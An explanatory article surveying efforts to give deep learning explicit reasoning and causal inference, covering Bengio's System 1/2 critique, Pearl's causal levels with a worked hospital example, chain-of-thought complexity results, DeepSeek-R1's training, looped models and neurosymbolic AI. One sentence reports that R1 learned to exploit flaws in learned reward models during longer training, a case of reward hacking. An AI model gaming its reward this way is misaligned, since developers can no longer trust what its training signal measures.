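# Adding explicit reasoning and causal inference to deep learning: progress so far and estimates of the time remaining

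## What deep learning was said to lack, and what counts as adding it

Deep learning is a way for computers to learn from examples, and most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people now use is based on it. An engineer sets up a neural network, which consists of many simple numerical units connected in layers, and feeds it examples. An algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and slightly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the error. After enough of these adjustments, the network can recognise faces or turn speech into text, even though nobody has programmed it with a definition of a nose or a vowel.

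In symbolic AI, the older tradition, programmers write facts as logical expressions and add rules for deriving new expressions from old ones, so anyone can follow the program's reasoning line by line. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, compare the two approaches in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). In a logic program, a symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning only from its relations to other symbols. A neural network turns the word "Tuesday" into a vector, a long list of numbers, similar to the one for "Thursday". Much of what the network learns about one day therefore carries over to the other, without anyone writing a rule about weekdays.

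Language models are neural networks trained on text to predict missing or upcoming words. Nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer. For each word, the network computes how relevant every other word in the passage is to it and mixes in their vectors accordingly. Language models grew quickly, from 1.5 billion adjustable connection strengths in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 175 billion in its successor, GPT-3, which wrote noticeably better text.

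By 2019, people already disagreed about whether growth of this kind would be enough. Some of those who had done most to make deep learning work thought it had a gap in deliberate reasoning and in handling cause and effect.

### The diagnosis of 2019 to 2021

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, set out his version in a December 2019 keynote at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He borrowed a distinction from psychology, made famous by Daniel Kahneman, between System 1, which is fast, intuitive judgement that people often can't explain, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thought. According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), Bengio illustrated the two with driving. People can chat while driving through their own neighbourhood because they have seen it hundreds of times, but in an unfamiliar city they stop talking, read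 the signs and consult a map.

He claimed that deep learning had become good at system 1 and had hardly begun on system 2, in which he included programming, planning and logic. All three involve explicit reasoning, which means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the reasoner can state and someone else can check. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, offered a similar rule of thumb in 2016. He wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

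The strange city also illustrates the second part of Bengio's complaint, which concerns changed conditions. Machine learning usually assumes that the cases a system will meet come from the same distribution as the examples it learned from. Engineers enforce this assumption by collecting data from many times and places, shuffling it, and setting part of it aside for testing, so that the test data resembles the training data. Bengio objected that shuffling destroys information about how the world changes from one time or place to the next, which a learner needs to cope with the next change. A person who puts on sunglasses receives very different visual input and adapts almost at once. Bengio said the networks of 2019 were not very robust to such shifts. Researchers call the missing ability out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on cases that differ systematically from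 the training data.

Two years later Bengio, LeCun and Hinton gave much the same list. Supervised learning, where people label each example, needed too much data, and learning by trial and reward needed far too many trials. Current systems adapted to changed conditions less well than people do. They wrote that the use of deep learning for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". They thought more data and computation would improve existing systems a lot, but that these deficiencies "cannot be overcome by scaling alone".

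They give a short calculation for the first item. A label that picks out one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits. With a thousand categories, that is about ten bits per picture, less than a computer file uses to store two letters of text. A reward also conveys only a few bits. Images, sound and video carry much more, so a learner that could extract structure from raw observation would need far fewer labels and trials. People seem to learn this way, picking up enough background knowledge by watching the world that they can learn to drive in hours.

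The paper also gives an example of better generalisation. A person who has never experienced anything like driving on the moon can still think about how to do it, by combining what they already know about things like steering and low gravity in a new way. Bengio and his co-authors call this systematic generalisation. It works even on combinations that would be extremely unlikely in the training data, as long as they follow patterns the person already knows. With practice, the new skill stops requiring conscious attention and passes from system 2 to system 1.

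The keynote and the paper advocate a research programme, and they argue mostly from examples and from comparison with human learners. There is good support for the claim that the systems of 2019 failed in these ways. TechTalks mentions, for example, that OpenAI's network for the video game Dota needed 45,000 years' worth of play before it beat the world champions. The claim that larger systems of the same kind would go on failing is a prediction, and one result in the paper itself is awkward for it. Integration seems to be a clear case of a task that calls for a deliberate sequence of steps, yet the paper reports, with some surprise, that transformers had already learned to solve integrals and differential equations symbolically.

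Bengio also changed his view of scale. By June 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he thought language models had become competent simply through scale, and faster than he had expected. He still thought they had captured understanding only at an intuitive, system 1 level, but their progress made him think the remaining gap might close soon.

### The argument over symbols

Symbolic AI was built for the abilities on the system 2 list, but in 2019 Bengio rejected both returning to it and joining it to a neural network. He argued that symbolic systems depend on engineers who write the rules by hand, which becomes a bottleneck as the task grows, and that they cope badly with uncertain and messy input. In the keynote he said that he did not mean "rule" in the symbolic sense, and when an audience member described his proposal as a hybrid, he rejected the label. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton take the same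 position. They want networks that can manipulate abstract variables and recombine pieces of knowledge, as the symbolic programme hoped to, while still computing with vectors and learning by small adjustments. Around 2022 Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* reported that Bengio and LeCun both saw no reason why deep learning systems could not be made to reason, and quoted Bengio's argument that humans, too, use some kind of neural net.

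Later in December 2019 Bengio met Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of deep learning, for a two-hour debate in Montreal. Smith (2020) reports in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* that they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but differed over terminology and the history of the field. Earlier that month, though, Bengio had refused the word "hybrid". The word probably covers both attaching a hand-written logic engine to a network, which Bengio opposed, and giving a network some of the abilities that logic engines have, which he was trying to do himself. He and Marcus could therefore agree on the abilities and still disagree about how a system should get them.

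### Seeing, doing and imagining

"Understanding cause and effect" is vaguer than "reasoning in steps", and people who agree that machines lack it may mean different things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, took part in a December 2020 sequel to the Montreal debate. In a longer script of his talk, posted on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), he describes what has happened to causality over three decades as its "domestication", having earlier used the word "mathematization". Causal inference in this sense means using data and assumptions to work out what would happen if someone took an action, or what would have happened had things been different.

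Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. At the level of seeing, we ask what we can infer from an observation, for example how likely a patient is to recover given that she took the drug. At the level of doing, we ask about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, for example how likely she is to recover if we give her the drug. Pearl writes the intervention as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. At the level of imagining, we ask about a counterfactual, for example whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

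These can sound like three phrasings of one question, and an example shows that they have different answers. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half a mild form. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and to 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild patients, the figures are 90% and 80%. For a thousand patients the hospital's records look like this:

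| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 patients, 200 recovered | 100 patients, 40 recovered |
| Mild | 100 patients, 90 recovered | 400 patients, 320 recovered |
| All | 500 patients, 290 recovered (58%) | 500 patients, 360 recovered (72%) |

An observer who looks only at the bottom row sees that patients on the drug do worse, 58% against 72%. As a description of the records this is perfectly accurate. If all you know about a patient is that she took the drug, then 58% is the right estimate of her chance, because taking the drug is a sign that she was probably a severe case. The calculation weights each group by its share among the people who took the drug:

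P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58

P(recovery | no drug) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.72

But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe wants to know what the drug does. Imagine that the hospital gives it to everybody. The doctors' habit of picking out severe cases no longer matters, and the treated group is now half severe and half mild, like the patients as a whole. Then imagine that the hospital gives it to nobody, and the same holds for the untreated group. So the weights change to one half each:

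P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60

The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. It looked harmful because doctors gave it mostly to patients who were less likely to recover anyway.

The table alone can't show whether the drug helps. Splitting the patients by severity relied on the assumptions that severity came before the drug and influenced who got it, and that nothing else influenced both treatment and recovery. Suppose instead that the hospital records severity a week after treatment, that doctors assign the drug by coin toss, and that the drug itself makes many cases severe. Every cell of the table could be the same, but severity would now be one of the drug's effects. The right comparison would then be the bottom row, where the drug cuts recovery from 72% to 58%. The same records therefore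 support using the drug under the first set of assumptions and avoiding it under the second. Choosing between them requires either some knowledge of how the data arose or an experiment.

The example also connects causality with Bengio's worry about changed conditions. A network trained on these records to predict recovery from treatment alone will be accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. If the hospital then decides to treat everyone, and the first story is true, the network will predict that 58% of patients recover, but 70% will. Only the prescribing will have changed, not the drug or the disease. Bengio suggested in the keynote that a learner facing such a shift should try to infer what the intervention was and which variable it changed, and his technical programme began with this idea.

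Counterfactual questions require still more information. One such question is whether a severe patient in the first story who recovered after taking the drug would have recovered without it. The recovery rates of 50% with the drug and 40% without it can't settle this, even if they come from a flawless randomised trial, because different mixes of patients can produce the same rates. Among 100 severe patients in one hospital, 40 might recover with or without the drug, 10 only with it, and 50 in neither case. In another hospital, 50 might recover only with the drug, 40 only without it, and 10 in neither case. Both hospitals would have the same two recovery rates, but if every patient were treated, the drug would have made the difference for 10 of the 50 who recovered (20%) in the first hospital and for all 50 in the second.

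A trial cannot distinguish these hospitals, because each patient either gets the drug or does not, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Distinguishing them requires an assumption about how individual patients respond. For instance, if we can assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, the second hospital is ruled out and the answer is 20%. Such an assumption has to come from an understanding of the mechanism, such as what the drug does in the body.

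### What would count as a breakthrough

In June 2023, Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that the projects to design superhuman AI may take "many more decades" if we are lucky. He also thought it quite possible that current proposals for adding system 2 abilities would radically improve performance in "a matter of a few years".

The two halves concern different events. Superhuman AI, as Bengio defines it there, outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. A large jump in performance from better reasoning is more modest and could arrive in a few years, even if superhuman AI took decades. Bengio puts both on one scale because he believes the pieces still missing from superhuman AI are mostly system 2 abilities. Someone who thought other large pieces were also missing, such as physical skill, could accept both his short estimate for reasoning and his long estimate for superhuman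 AI.

His other statements from that period have the same wide range and vary in what it is a range for. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July, Bengio (2023) said that human-level AI could come within two decades and possibly within a few years. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Bengio wrote that he, Hinton and LeCun all place AGI, or artificial general intelligence, somewhere between a few years and a few decades away. (He attached a numerical interval to superhuman AI too.)

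People in this debate use "breakthrough" for at least four different achievements, and much of the argument over dates comes from treating them as one.

Human-level scores on reasoning tests are the easiest to observe. Answering the drug problem correctly in an examination is a real achievement for a language model. But the problem is standard in statistics teaching, and the model's training data may include dozens of similar problems.

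Reliable generalisation to new conditions is a stricter requirement. To test for it, one would change the story so that severity comes after treatment, or add an irrelevant variable, and check whether the model still answers correctly. A model with excellent scores could fail this test, and the failure would stay hidden if the test questions came from the same source as the training examples, as they ordinarily do.

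In correct causal inference from evidence, by contrast, nobody tells the system which variable influences which. It receives the hospital's raw records and has to advise on whether to prescribe. Since the records fit both causal explanations, no person or machine could get the answer from them alone. A good reasoner would notice this and ask when the hospital measured severity, or propose a trial. A plain statistical program can carry out the adjustment once a person has supplied the causal assumptions, but nobody would call that program generally intelligent.

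AGI, broadly meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, is the broadest of the four terms and the hardest to put a date on, partly because definitions differ. In his Senate statement, Bengio reserves the term for systems that act on their own, work across fields, and equal or outdo people at most or all knowledge work. Such a system would presumably have to reason in steps and cope with new conditions at least as well as people do. It is less clear how much causal inference it would need, since many competent professionals would misread the table above.

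A researcher who says that machines already reason and one who says that the breakthrough is decades off may both be right, because they may mean different things by reasoning. Researchers also disagree about what to build. One group holds that trained networks already learn to reason if they write out intermediate steps and training rewards them for answers that an automatic test can confirm. Marcus and others think that engineers must build symbols and logic into the system, because networks will not reliably learn them from data. Bengio and researchers close to him want to design causal structure into the learning process, so that a network acquires separable mechanisms and can work out how an intervention affects them. LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He would begin with systems that learn from video and other observation how the world changes, then plan by predicting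 the results of their own actions.

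## The view that trained networks already learn to reason

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio described the missing breakthrough as combining GPT-4's knowledge and language skills with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a search procedure to play out many continuations before it picks a move. It improved by playing against itself and favouring moves that led to wins.

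AlphaGo planned better than people do, but it knew only Go, and its programmers had supplied the rules. GPT-4, by contrast, had learned about almost every subject from text, but Bengio thought that systems like it reasoned and planned less well than people and were often inconsistent.

Later that year OpenAI released o1, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to write a long chain of thought before answering. Neither model contains a logic engine or a built-in representation of cause and effect, and supporters of the view see this as evidence that such components are unnecessary.

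### What written steps add

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token is added to the input for the next. If a user asks for the product of 17 and 24 straight away, the model has to produce it with almost no intermediate work. A chain of thought is the text that the model writes before its answer, such as "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408".

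In 2022 researchers found that models did much better on such problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, noted the stranger finding that worked examples help even when their steps are wrong. They concluded that the form of the steps may matter as much as their content, and looked for the reason in the structure of the transformer.

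A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on all the tokens at once. It can therefore do a huge number of operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence, however long the input is. For example, a transformer might be given five differently coloured cups in a row and a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges the whole row. Finding the final order requires combining all the shuffles. Even combining them in pairs, then combining the results, and so on, takes more rounds as the list gets longer. If the transformer writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle, each pass only has to apply one shuffle to the last order written.

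Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they need, makes this precise. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. P is the much broader class of problems that an ordinary sequential program can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what happens between the two as the chain gets longer, for an input of n tokens:

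| Number of written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a program can solve with log n memory; they know of no concrete problem where these steps help |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

They show that the extra steps are enough by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the construction in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of these results. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way the head moved. To compute the next step, the transformer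 adds up all the moves so far to find the head's current position. It then looks back to the last time the head was in that position and reads the symbol written then. The chain of thought serves as the machine's memory, and t steps of the machine take t tokens.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, but combining permutations (the cups problem), repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit seem to require one step after another. On these last three tasks, models that answered directly needed a great many layers or failed, while models that wrote out steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

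The theorems assume a fixed number of layers and an input that grows without limit, so they don't rule out a deep model answering short problems directly. They also depend on unproven conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. If the two were equal, which would astonish most complexity theorists, a transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input might gain nothing in principle from polynomially many steps. If the precision is fixed, the gain doesn't depend on any conjecture, because direct answers are then confined to AC⁰, a class without majority gates, and mathematicians have proved that the cups problem lies outside it.

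Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses a slightly modified architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that weighs how relevant other tokens are. This seems less of a worry now, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual form of attention can imitate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as needed.

A larger gap lies between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. The theorems show that suitable connection strengths exist, but not that training will find them. A polynomial number of steps can also be far too many to run, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Still, the theorems remove one objection to this view, that a transformer is the wrong kind of machine for long sequential reasoning. They show that it can represent such reasoning if it writes enough steps.

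### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI described the training of o1 only in outline, but DeepSeek-AI (2025) described its own method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company started from a model that had learned to predict text. It first trained a version, R1-Zero, without worked solutions to imitate, because the company suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try.

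Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times. For each question, the model writes a group of 16 answers, which differ because it picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities. A program then gives each answer a checkable reward. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model gets a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the result in the required places, but nobody grades the reasoning itself. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

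"Better" here means better than the rest of the group. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight answers, of which one is correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (I.e. leave out the reward for format.) The mean is 0.125, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are:

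correct answer: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

The algorithm pushes the correct answer up seven times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down (+2.65 against −0.38). If seven answers were correct and one was wrong, each correct answer would get +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65, so rare successes and rare failures have the most influence.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on problems that the model solves some of the time. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts will contain no correct answer about 85% of the time. So the method needs a capable model to begin with, which is one source of the dispute over whether such training creates new abilities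 or makes existing ones more reliable.

The reward is also crude, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake but still reaches the right result, training reinforces the mistake too. The method relies on good steps appearing more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, averaged over many thousands of answers. Two safeguards limit how much a lucky group of answers can change the model. The algorithm stops giving credit once an answer's probability has changed by more than a set factor, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek-AI updated every 400 steps.

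R1-Zero's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also became much longer, although the training did not reward length. The model began to check its results and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when reviewing its work. DeepSeek-AI believes this shows that a model with the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies on its own.

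The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to use long chains of reasoning without a stage of imitating human solutions. It is weaker evidence that the model invented habits such as checking its work and changing its mind, because the text it had learned from presumably included many people doing both, and the later training may have selected habits the model already had. This distinction hardly matters for the view that trained networks already learn to reason, since in either case the network acquired the habits without extra components.

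R1-Zero's chains of reasoning were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore began with thousands of examples in a conversational style and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The later round of imitation used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1. A reward for sticking to one language made the chains more readable but slightly reduced performance.

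For requests without a checkable answer, DeepSeek-AI trained other neural networks to predict which response people would prefer. It used these networks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit their flaws when trained with them for longer.

In terms of Bengio's formula, R1 has GPT-4's kind of knowledge and learns from results as AlphaGo did, but it has only part of AlphaGo's way of planning. AlphaGo tries out moves on a simulated board, and a network evaluates the resulting positions. R1 has no separate program for this, so any search it does takes place in the text, when it gives up one approach and tries another. AlphaGo could also generate as many practice games as its training required, because the rules of Go determine who wins, whereas R1 needed people to supply questions with known answers or tests.

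Supporters of the view can reasonably count this in their favour, because if a network can learn to search by writing, nobody needs to build the search procedure. But R1 improved most on tasks where, as in Go, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. So R1 seems to have achieved a good part of the combination that Bengio described, mainly for such tasks.

### Spending more computation on each answer

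Reasoning models also gave engineers another way to improve results. For years the usual method had been to train a larger network on more data. With a reasoning model, they can keep the same network and use more computation when it answers a question.

The most direct way is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. R1-Zero learned to do this during training, and its chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

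Another way is to sample several answers and select one. DeepSeek-AI raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% by taking the most common of 16 answers to each question. Voting works because errors can be split among many different wrong answers. If a model is right only 40% of the time but its errors are spread over a dozen answers, the correct answer will usually be the most common. But if the errors are all the same, voting will usually select the wrong answer, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

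With a reliable checker, one correct answer is enough, so no vote is needed. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A proof checker or unit tests can then pick out the successful attempt. For most questions outside mathematics and programming, no checker is that reliable, so engineers have to use a trained network to estimate how good an answer is.

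The method closest to AlphaGo is explicit search, in which a program builds a tree of partial solutions, scores them and extends the promising ones. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) mentions several systems that attach such a search to a language model, and projects that train the model on written records of searches so that it learns to search in its own text. The attached program is arguably separate reasoning machinery, so only the models trained on search records fully fit the view that trained networks already learn to reason.

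The theorems above suggest that these methods aren't interchangeable. Sixteen chains written in parallel are no deeper than one. If a model can't track the cups without writing down the intermediate orders, a longer chain can help because each step uses the result of the one before, but a vote among sixteen immediate guesses won't. Sampling helps more when the model can solve the problem but doesn't do so every time.

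### Reasoning without writing

A written chain is an odd way for a neural network to pass information from one step to the next. The network's internal state at each token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To write a token, the network reduces this vector to one choice from a fixed vocabulary, and on the next pass it has to build a new state from what it wrote. Hao and colleagues add that most words in a chain only make it read fluently, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computation for each.

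Coconut is a method for training a language model to reason without writing out its steps in words. The model takes the vector from its last layer, called a continuous thought, and feeds it straight back in as the next input. A model doesn't learn to use these vectors from questions and answers alone, so training begins with written chains of reasoning and replaces the steps with continuous thoughts one at a time, starting from the beginning of the chain, until no written steps remain.

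GPT-2, a small model even then, scored 97.0% with Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through statements of the form "every A is a B". It scored 77.5% with written chains, which used more than three times as many tokens. Coconut also seemed to let the model keep several paths open at once. In one puzzle the model first gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a step that led nowhere, and one thought later gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch, whereas with a written chain it would have had to choose a branch earlier.

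The full results are less favourable to continuous thoughts than the comparison with written chains is. When Hao and colleagues kept the gradual training but replaced the continuous thoughts with meaningless pause tokens, the model scored 96.6% on the same puzzles. With nothing in their place, it scored 95.5%. Most of the improvement on ProsQA must therefore have come from the training schedule. The evidence is clearer on school mathematics, where continuous thoughts carried useful information, but less than written chains did. The model scored 16.5% without any steps, 24.1% with pause tokens, 34.1% with continuous thoughts and 42.9% with written chains.

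Another method does more computation on a single token by passing it through more layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) but only eight layers. Two layers take in the text and two produce the output. The four in the middle form a loop, which the user can run any number of times. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training so that the model would learn to improve its state on each loop without depending on a fixed number.

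At its highest settings, the model used as much computation as an ordinary one with 50 billion parameters. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more loops, and they kept rising for longer on school mathematics than on easier questions. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that the accuracy of smaller looped models rises with the logarithm of the effective number of layers, so each doubling of depth adds roughly the same number of points. It also argues that a looped model can simulate a written chain of thought.

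*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), co-written by Bengio, applied the idea with far more training data. Its Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, go through their layers four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters across a wide range of tests. Controlled experiments suggested that looping helped the models combine the facts they had but not store more, as one would expect if the extra depth went into reasoning.

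Loops also have drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so the user waits longer, and that standard software uses more memory because it stores a separate set of intermediate results for each loop. Geiping and colleagues had presented low memory use as an advantage of loops over long written chains, and their model can share stored results between loops, so the difference in memory use depends on the implementation. More loops can also make predictions worse, as *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) notes in its account of recent work.

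*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) makes the most vivid case for repeated computation with a much smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and at most 7 million parameters. It learns from solved examples of one kind of puzzle, such as Sudoku, and isn't a language model. It keeps a proposed solution and a set of working notes, stored as vectors, in memory. The network updates the notes six times, then uses them to revise the solution. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds.

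The model solved 87% of a collection of very hard Sudokus after training on only a thousand of them. It also scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. In October 2025 these scores were higher than those of most language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, although the model had less than 0.01% of their parameters. Its performance seems to depend heavily on how it is trained. In one of Jolicoeur-Martineau's own tests, the Sudoku score fell to 56.5% when the training algorithm adjusted the network using only the last step of each cycle. The results show that a tiny network can learn to correct its own attempts at a well-defined puzzle, but not that it could acquire broad knowledge.

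Reasoning in hidden states supports the claim that networks can learn to work through a problem in steps, but it isn't explicit reasoning of the kind Bengio placed under system 2, because other people can't readily check the steps. It is disputed whether a written chain reflects how the model got its answer, but a person can at least read it, which isn't possible with a vector that has gone around a loop 32 times. Researchers can sometimes decode parts of a hidden state, as Hao and colleagues did when they found intermediate results of a calculation in a continuous thought, but this takes separate research for each model.

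### The position by 2026

DeepSeek-AI's claim that the right incentives are enough is still the boldest version of the view. Bengio's assessment changed between 2024 and 2025. In *The future of AI*, slides for a September 2025 talk to European financial regulators, Bengio (2025) listed reasoning among the main gaps that remained before AGI, but he described the problem as "still some incoherences" and the past year's progress as outstanding. He called planning a special form of reasoning, in which AI was still worse than people but improving exponentially. He no longer described a breakthrough yet to be made. However, he didn't claim in the slides that training alone will close the gaps, and his work on causal structure belongs to a different approach.

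The 2026 technical papers in this line mostly assume that a network can learn multi-step reasoning, and debate where to put the extra computation. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) favours repeated passes through the same layers over more tokens, because the input then stays the same length however many passes the model makes. According to *LoopCoder-v2*, a central aim of looped models is to run more loops on harder inputs, so that the reasoning happens in hidden states.

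The theorists Kolaitis and Sengupta are more reserved. They think transformers have powerful mechanisms for computing with context, but that their abilities depend critically on resources such as depth and numerical precision. They think a central challenge for their field is to connect the theorems with the behaviour of real trained models, including where those models reach fundamental limits.

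## The view that symbols and logic must be built in

The training behind DeepSeek-R1 rewards any approach that gets right answers, but it can't guarantee that the approach will still work when the numbers or names change. Marcus has made this complaint about neural networks since the 1990s. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) uses the example of y = 3x + 2, an equation that gives anyone who has it the right y for any x. A network that has only seen pairs of x and y may reproduce all of them and still be wrong about an x far outside the range it saw.

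Marcus and like-minded researchers therefore want neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbols, rules, programs or a logic engine. The network would handle images, language and intuitive judgments, and the symbolic part would apply rules exactly.

### Rules that apply to every case

d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, imagines a system that learns from pictures of block towers that if X is taller than Y, and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. In logic the rule is

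GreaterThan(X, Y) ∧ GreaterThan(Y, Z) → GreaterThan(X, Z), for all X, Y and Z

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". X, Y and Z are variables, so any object can take their place, including a tower taller than any in the pictures. The rule also holds for numbers. A system that had learned it from blocks could reuse it for handwritten digits, whose pictures give no hint of which digit is larger.

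Explicit rules can also form long chains. If A implies B, B implies C and so on, the conclusion after a hundred steps is as certain as the premises. A network's steps are approximate, and d'Avila Garcez argues that their errors accumulate. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, a chain of a hundred steps would be correct only about 37% of the time. This estimate is too low for a model that detects and corrects some of its mistakes, as R1 learned to do, but a logic engine doesn't make such mistakes.

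Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, add that a hallmark of logical reasoning is that one symbol can be swapped for another, so an argument that is valid for Ana is also valid for Bo. They suspect that language models do well on problems like those in their training data but struggle with slight variations. They conclude that a solver separate from the language model is unavoidable.

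The argument does not fully support that conclusion. Even if today's models make mistakes when names are changed, some network might learn to ignore names, and the theorems on chain of thought show that a transformer can represent procedures that do. The argument works better as a point about guarantees. A solver's design ensures that it treats all names alike, but engineers can only test a trained network on a sample of names and hope that it treats the rest the same way.

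Exact rules also have a drawback, because a false rule gives wrong answers wherever it applies. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as logic, now holds more than 25 million statements. From "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", it can infer that seeing your child would make you smile, but many parents are exceptions, at least some of the time. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses both networks and symbols, says in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that turning common sense into mathematics is almost surely a bad idea. She would use symbols only where they help. Belle and Marcus think neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

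### Ways of combining networks and logic

The word "neurosymbolic" covers a large family of systems. d'Avila Garcez distinguishes integrated systems, in which engineers put logic into the network's structure or training, from hybrid systems, in which a network exchanges results with a separate symbolic program.

A driving system might have the rule that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. Engineers can build this in by penalising the network during training whenever its outputs break the rule. The network will then usually comply, but Belle and Marcus warn that it may not always do so after training. Alternatively, engineers can add a final layer that gives forbidden combinations of outputs a probability of zero and scales up the others to compensate. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*,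 describe the first method as encouraging compliance and the second as enforcing it. Even enforcement only guarantees that the outputs are consistent with one another, so a car whose network mistakes a red light for a green one can obey the rule and still drive through the red light.

d’Avila Garcez would go further and have logic and network reshape each other. His cycle extracts rules from a partly trained network, reasons about them, trains the results back into a more compact network, and then repeats. He admits that extraction is the main bottleneck, and that for networks as large as language models it may be impossible. He would therefore extract knowledge from small parts of a network while it is still learning.

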